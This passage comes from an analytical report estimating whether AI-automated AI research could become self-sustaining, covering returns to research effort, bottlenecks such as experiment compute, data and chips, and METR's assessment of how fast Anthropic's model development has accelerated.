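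The formula assumes a steady rate of improvement, so its ratio underestimates the true r if progress was already speeding up. Effort would then have been more than offsetting the growing difficulty. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the arrival of reasoning models did raise the rate.

The two largest corrections partly offset each other. Dividing the language-model estimate of 1.89 by three to account for compute, then doubling it to account for post-training, gives about 1.3. The same corrections reduce the estimate of 0.96 based on OpenAI's inputs to about 0.65. We therefore cannot tell from the historical method whether r is above or below the threshold. The method does make very high values of r unlikely for a feedback loop with fixed compute, unless research labour can largely replace experiments.

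### Where the 15 per cent threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues get their threshold by splitting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three terms:

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 because efficiency, staff and experiment compute have all roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute, which is about 6.5, so a 1 per cent rise in compute adds about 0.065 points. They assume that better methods raise capability as much as extra compute does. Gundlach and colleagues' results call that assumption into question.

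The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

This growth compounds with each point. The unrounded threshold is a continuous rate of 0.154 per point, so research effort would have to grow by a factor of e^1.54, or about 4.7, over ten points, and almost 12-fold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The 9 per cent per point implied by Anthropic staff's reports compounds to a factor of only 2.4 over ten points.

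Even that figure is based on counting a fourfold rise in labour productivity as a fourfold rise in research effort. If labour contributes a third of research effort and compute does not change, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over 16 points, that is a rise of 3 per cent per point instead of 9.

Coding speed is a less direct measure of research speed, because researchers do more than write code. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher works only 1.8 times faster overall, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Using that number directly in the calculation would give 13 per cent per point, close to the threshold, but nobody has shown that eight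 times the code produces eight times the research.

Another way to estimate the middle term does not rely on what staff say about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the value of a more capable model, measured in extra copies of the old one, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on inference if the true figure is 30 per cent, and all of it if the figure is 15 per cent.

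No company publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A higher share strengthens the feedback, but it also means research inputs are growing faster than the calibration assumes. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, r is now below 1.

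The 15 per cent threshold therefore depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. With the chess estimate of 0.83, it rises to almost 19 per cent. Even so, the loop probably fell short of the threshold in mid-2026, because 9 per cent is an overestimate.

### Capability and efficiency as separate channels

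In the standard growth equation, research labour is a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. AI progress feeds back into research through capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a unit of inference compute yields on the tasks that AI already does.

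AI progress sustains its own acceleration only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency rises while capability stalls, AI does its share of the work with less and less computing power, but progress is still held up by the work that people have to do. If capability rises while efficiency stalls, the same chips supply the same total amount of AI labour, which has to be spread over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and the lower one determines whether the acceleration continues.

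Tadepalli estimates efficiency with a weighted average of the first four estimates in the table above, giving half the weight to the cost of running models. By this average, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. Dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of staff gives 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because no public list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of length and infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. The formula is

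r for capability = (k × s × h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × g)

Here h is the growth rate of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so h = 1.93. The share of that growth due to software, s, is estimated at 46 per cent. The constant k describes how research work is spread over long and short tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The growth rate of staff, g, is 0.86, and σ, which measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, is 0.61. These values give a result of 3.45.

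The estimated return to research is 3.45 for capability but 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the research workforce, while capability gets an extra boost because each task AI takes over frees people to concentrate on the remaining tasks, where they are the bottleneck. Doubling cumulative research effort raises the limit that human labour places on research about 11-fold, but makes AI only 2.1 times more efficient.

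Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Efficiency was the weaker channel in 80 per cent of the draws. In 49 per cent of them both channels were above 1, in 37 per cent only capability was, in 7 per cent only efficiency was, and in 7 per cent neither was. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

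The ranking of the two channels is more reliable than either number, but it has weak points. The value of k is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the capability figure to about 1.4, which is still above the other channel's 1.07.

The efficiency figure depends on how much weight is given to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains independent of scale were tiny. Leaving that estimate out raises the figure to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower it to 0.1. Tadepalli also counts better work on an automated task as a gain in efficiency, while the data mostly track the cost of reaching a fixed score. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, it could therefore improve faster on Tadepalli's measure than the estimate allows. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so the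 49 per cent is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

Tadepalli's near-even result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loop falls short of the threshold. Their calibration covers the period up to mid-2026, while Tadepalli's condition describes where progress would head in the long run, as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. The loop could therefore be too weak today and still be on course to pass the threshold.

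### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful missing figure is how fast efficiency is improving at the leading companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. Public estimates of training compute have become unreliable since 2024, and companies could fix that by disclosing how much they used for each model. Disclosing results at several scales would help even more, because it would show which methods work on a fixed stock of chips and which need ever larger training runs.

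Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These shares would give a better measure of total research effort, and the share spent on running AI systems would show whether AI labour is close to the half of the budget that their condition seems to require.

Historical data cannot show how well labour substitutes for compute, because both grew together. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, which would cost less than varying human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. Testing whether improvements carry over to the largest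 models would take a training run of that size, so only a few companies could do it.

Companies already have some useful data. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals. With the full list, Tadepalli could measure the automated share directly instead of inferring it from the length of tasks. Chan and colleagues argue that voluntary reporting is too patchy, and that governments should consider requiring companies to give standardised figures to officials and independent auditors.

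## Checking what could hold the feedback back

When r is above 1, automated research accelerates for as long as nothing else runs short. But AI directly supplies only research labour. Experiments also need chips, models need data, and a training run takes months no matter how many researchers there are. Whether a shortage stops the feedback depends largely on how well extra labour can make up for it.

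### Experiment compute

Researchers usually test an idea by training small models with and without it. If a company's automated workforce grows a hundredfold but its supply of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a hundredth as much compute for experiments as before. The researchers could think harder about which experiments to run, or they could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

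Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like lorries and drivers. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains little from a hundredth driver. The table shows a company that at first depends equally on labour and compute, then gets more labour but no more compute.

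| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | No change |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold | No change |
| 1,000,000-fold | 250,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | No change |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which seems unlikely.

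Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 3 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 3. Their 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

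This estimate treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in every year. But leading models keep growing, and an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 may reveal little about a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing research compute by the compute used to train each company's models. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

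The two results differ because, relative to wages, computing got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Throughout the period, companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. If the other input is computing, they were shifting money towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if computing and staff were substitutes. Measured in experiments, they were spending a growing share on the input whose price was rising, as they would if staff could not replace experiments.

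Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data is therefore constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. For these estimates, the exact ratio matters less than whether it changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. If that ratio had held in every year, the estimate of σ would be the same.

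The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, below the threshold, if compute is priced differently. Even with a σ of 0.89, research could accelerate a lot before effort reaches its ceiling. By the formula behind the table, research effort could rise about 325-fold if compute initially contributes half of it, and about 30-fold if compute initially contributes two-thirds.

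The main way to get around a shortage of experiment compute is to learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and that more research could improve these predictions. A one-off improvement would raise the limit that compute places on progress, but not remove it. For progress to continue accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

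### Research judgement and other hard-to-automate tasks

Researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them, so better judgement has the same effect as more compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight unpublished AI research tasks, which include selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes the code, so differences in coding skill have little effect on the comparison. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

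Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

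These gains ease the compute limit by getting more research out of the same compute. In the table's σ = 0.5 case, getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment would raise the ceiling on research effort from 2-fold to 4.6-fold. If judgement kept improving, the ceiling would keep rising, even with a fixed stock of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. On their tasks, each point has recently made experiment compute about 15 per cent more productive. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on experiments and half on running AI researchers, and that one more point is worth as much as having 25 per cent more AI researchers. Each point then raises research effort by about 20 per cent, which meets the condition. If the company instead spends a third on experiments,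 a third on AI researchers and a third on human staff, the increase is only about 13 per cent, which falls short.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether thinking can replace experiments. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 reason much more between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but its total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit. Still, this is closer to the evidence we need than company spending records are, because the experiment deliberately varied the amount of AI labour.

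The results may not carry over to research inside a leading company. The test used a single chip, far less hardware than the clusters such companies use, and its tasks came with a fast, reliable score. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. Even within the test, the models had weaknesses. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easier to mistake noise for progress.

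None of the 540 official model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structurally new component. None of the human submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence against AI creativity than it seems. The human experts mostly combined published methods, and inventing something new may bring little benefit within a 40-hour budget.

AI may be unable to do some other research tasks at all. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. To see how much a few such tasks could slow progress, suppose AI did everything else instantly and people moved to the work that remained. In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, total research could then rise by at most

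(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ at 0, leaving people a tenth of the tasks would limit the gain to tenfold. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit would be 366-fold. If people kept half the tasks, the limits would be twofold and about sixfold. A small remainder of human work is therefore compatible with a large acceleration unless research tasks are very strict complements, but the remainder has to keep shrinking if the acceleration is to continue.

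### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet text will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. Expert examples may also become less useful, since people may struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any person can.

Developers have got round this in some fields by letting models learn from their own attempts. A model tries a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checking is fast and cheap. Much of AI research can also be checked this way, because an agent can change a training method and observe whether the new model learns faster. In biology, a model may have to wait for a slow, expensive or noisy laboratory result. Ord warns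 that without a clean way to score a model's output, performance could level off even with unlimited compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and results on four of their AI research tasks, and the models usually built their own tests instead. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54 times, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores, and with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. But the two models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so there is no sign that progress from one model to the next is slower when the score is hidden.

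Researchers disagree about how much progress has depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues in an essay that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They contrast this with a 2024 paper in which Ho and others attribute most of the progress to methods that get more out of the same data. If Millidge is right, some past gains will be hard to repeat, because a developer can filter poor text out of its training data only once. Data for later stages of training is easier to expand, and AI can help create the exercises that models practise on.

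For these reasons, a shortage of data seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the feedback in AI research. Models could quickly get better at improving other models, while skills that are slow or hard to check lag behind.

### Training time and work that has to happen in sequence

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Adding researchers cannot shorten the run much, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. As the 17-month example showed, a three-month delay between generations can roughly double the time progress takes to reach ten times its current pace.

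Developers may avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further. Ord proposes requiring leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, both for initial training and for later training on checkable tasks. Forecasters could then see whether the rounds were getting shorter or had reached a minimum length.

Economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a related limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. In the standard growth equation, a large enough workforce can produce any rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster, and a million times as many make it a thousand times faster. Trammell argues that this relationship cannot hold for very large workforces. No number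 of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

AI research has the same problem, because more chips let a company run more experiments side by side but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid duplication and learn from one another's results. Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for anything that lets more researchers work productively at once, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is smaller, the number of researchers or the number who can work productively at once.

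The consequences depend on how fast that ability improves. If it keeps up with the number of automated researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If it grows more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

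A limit on how many researchers a company can coordinate may not show up in past data. Suppose a company could coordinate ten times as many researchers as it has, and that limit doubles every six months while its automated workforce doubles every three. The limit would have no effect for about 20 months. After that, research effort would double every six months instead of every three.

Automation could also loosen the limit. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The limit applies to the number of researchers, so AI could still speed up research by producing smarter researchers.

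Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, so this is mainly a reason to doubt forecasts of its timing. Those forecasts are weakest where they assume that a company can go from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones without losing much to duplicated work. Trammell suggests testing that assumption by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

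### Chips, memory and power

A shortage of new chips cannot stop a software-only feedback loop, which by definition runs on the chips that companies already have. But it does mean that software has to improve faster to maintain the same overall progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency alone would have to grow twelvefold a year to maintain that pace, which is about 2.3 times as fast on a log scale. AI could therefore greatly accelerate software progress without the models visibly improving any faster.

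Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, or doubles every seven months. To sustain that growth, each new processor needs fast memory, advanced packaging to join the two, and a place in a data centre with a grid connection. Processors and these other inputs can barely substitute for one another, so the scarcest one limits how fast computing power can grow. Doubling processor output adds little usable computing power if memory production stays the same or the finished chips have no power supply.

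AI can help design chips, but factories and power lines still take years to build. Politics can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money could also run short if spending on AI has to grow much faster than the economy that pays for it.

Companies could ease part of the shortage by moving computing power on existing chips from customers to research, although this would cost them revenue. They also have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments, so a larger automated workforce can worsen the shortage of computing power for experiments.

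### Growth spurts

The growth spurts described earlier happen when AI improves one of two training processes but not the other. Because the compute needed for the two processes adds up, Cunningham and colleagues relate overall efficiency A to the efficiency of each process, A1 and A2, as follows:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let A1 and A2 both start at 2, so that A is 1. AI then doubles A2 again and again but cannot improve A1.

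| A2 | Compute for process 1 | Compute for process 2 | Overall efficiency A | Gain from the last doubling of A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | – |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 6% |

If each doubling of A2 took half as long as the last, anyone who measured only that process would see explosive growth, but overall efficiency, A, would never reach 2. If AI later learned to improve the other process and raised A1 to 32 as well, A would jump from 1.88 to 16. Progress would look like bursts separated by slow periods.

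The size of a burst depends on how much compute the improvable process uses at the start. If it used 90 per cent instead of half, overall efficiency could rise almost tenfold before the other process limited further gains. Some improvements also have low limits of their own. If the low-level code that runs a model uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed.

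Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with designing new model architectures. A rapid gain in one kind of efficiency is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A slowdown after such a gain is also weak evidence that the acceleration has ended for good, because AI may start to improve whatever is holding progress back.

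### How to recognise each bottleneck

No bottleneck had cancelled the early gains by October 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Most of the signs below would appear inside companies first, so outsiders would depend on what the companies disclose.

| Possible bottleneck | Sign that it is holding progress back | Sign that developers are getting round it |
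|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | AI researchers propose more and more experiments, but the queue for chips grows and improvements arrive no faster | Small experiments reliably predict what works in the largest training runs |
| Research judgement | AI runs many more experiments for each useful discovery, and people still choose the projects | AI's choices beat those of experts on large, open-ended projects without a clear score |
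| Other tasks that need people | Staff spend most of their time on a few tasks, and work piles up there | The share of research tasks that need people keeps falling |
| Data | Scores rise quickly in mathematics and programming but level off where answers are hard to check | Skills learned on checkable tasks improve performance on other tasks |
| Training time | Each generation still takes three months or more, even though the research for it finishes sooner | The time between generations falls, and each one still brings a similar gain |
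| Limits on parallel work | Doubling the number of agents on a fixed problem barely speeds up progress | Larger teams keep making faster progress as coordination tools improve |
| Chips, memory and power | Computing capacity takes longer than seven months to double, or finished chips wait for memory or electricity | Capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, or software progress speeds up enough to compensate |
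| Uneven improvement | One kind of efficiency soars while overall efficiency levels off | AI starts to improve the part of the process that now uses most of the compute |

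## Measuring the speed-up so far and AI's share in it

The best evidence on how far the feedback has already gone comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR published its assessment of the company on 5 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result as development running around twice as fast as a year earlier. A forecaster needs to know how reliable that figure is and how much of the increase AI caused, because extra staff or chips would speed up progress without any feedback.

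### METR's estimate of the pace

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis.

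The main measure was Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At the later rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Some of the models in the data were never released to the public, so METR dated them by the day when most Anthropic employees got access, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

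| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers, not only Anthropic | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Those assumptions matter because they affect how far apart the index places its hardest tests. The wider the spacing, the larger the newest models' gains appear, even though the test results are the same. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lowest estimate from the alternatives is 1.1, which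 would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later climb, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also widen the gap, since a company catching up improves faster than the field as a whole. The figure of 1.4 is therefore a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

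A single unusually good model could also make progress appear to accelerate. If one model lands well above the old trend and its successors improve at the old rate, a line fitted through all of them will be too steep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation, with one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible because they continue along the steeper line. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

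The estimate compares two average rates, so it does not show whether progress is still accelerating. A line with a single break would produce the same 1.9 as a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with seven candidate curves, including a straight line, a line with a single break and several curves that steepen continuously. On an index like this one, a single break would mean that Anthropic had moved to a faster exponential, while continuous steepening would mean superexponential growth. A year of data after the break is too little to choose between these two explanations with confidence.

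METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work. Anthropic's best models also already pass most of the tests in its benchmarks, which leaves fewer hard ones to measure further progress. Kinniment and colleagues had the same problem with public models and concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

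Benchmarks alone support the claim that Anthropic's progress had probably accelerated, by anywhere from slightly to nearly threefold. Most of the METR team settled on about twofold because of other evidence, which is not public.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

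Earlier steps in the forecast lacked figures much like these. Knowing the rate of algorithmic progress at a leading company, for instance, would narrow the estimates of r more than knowing any other number. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

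Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, and the METR team was not unanimous.

METR disclosed two possible threats to its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could make it lose access to companies in future. However, Mowshowitz recalls that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding did not confirm what they already believed. METR's central judgement deserves more weight than a company's own claim but less than a result that others could reproduce.

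### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a test based on almost the same quantity. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the test requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities to progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI doing the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

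Anthropic's public statements moved towards that line during 2026. In April it described the speed-up from AI as well short of twofold. In August, as Brinsa recounts, its public report called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

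METR read both versions. From the private figures it calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration on one of the company's leading indicators, so in its view "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

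In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it adds little to METR's estimate of the pace already reached.

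METR's comparison and the policy's test also use different baselines. METR measured against the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If Anthropic progressed slowly for part of that period, METR's ratio could be close to two even though the policy's ratio was lower. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold.

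### How much research AI leads

Anthropic has begun to publish a more direct indicator of automation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. By Anthropic's measure, the share of research that AI leads rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to about 26 per cent in August.

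That is a very fast rise, but AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster researchers work. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work without taking any human time, and researchers kept the same mix of tasks. They would work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent much of the time they saved on checking the results. It could also be larger, because AI can greatly speed up tasks that a person still leads, and those tasks do not count towards the 26 per cent.

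Another problem is that AI changes which work a company chooses to do, according to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If agents make it easy to run a thousand minor checks that nobody would have run before, AI's share of the work rises even if the checks contribute almost nothing. The measure is still useful for showing how far people have withdrawn from the research process.

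OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. In July, it had reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold. That figure, too, measures how much the company uses AI, not how much sooner it makes discoveries.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The eightfold rise in code at Anthropic is a popular piece of evidence because it is a count and not an opinion. In a METR note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa worked out what it implies for labour uplift, the number of times faster that researchers work with AI than without it. (Other METR staff disagree with the modelling.) Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI gives them no help with anything else. If research output depends equally on code and on other work, then

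labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer changes surprisingly little with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. The table gives three of Kwa's cases, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
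| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

When other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to produce eight times the code. When code can replace other work, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out. The eightfold rise also rules out a fixed mix of tasks. If every idea needed as much code as before, and coding once took half the time, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled code output.

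All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful. In METR's experiment of early 2025, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, that gives a labour uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

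Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for viewing long agent runs and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Some people may write more code because it has become more fun. On the other hand, AI surely gives some help with tasks other than coding, and that help is set at zero in the model. Kwa's central estimate is a labour uplift of about 2.5.

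Faster researchers still have to share the available chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A labour uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast if compute is unchanged. Capability also depends on training compute, whose growth does not speed up when researchers work faster. So if software accounted for half of past progress, researchers could produce eight times as much code while capabilities improved only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

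The code count is for the second quarter of 2026 and METR's estimate is for October, so the two need not match. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so labour uplift has probably grown since October. The count's growth is more useful than its level, because models' wordy code inflates the count, and most of that effect would already have been present by late 2025.

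### Why staff surveys are hard to interpret

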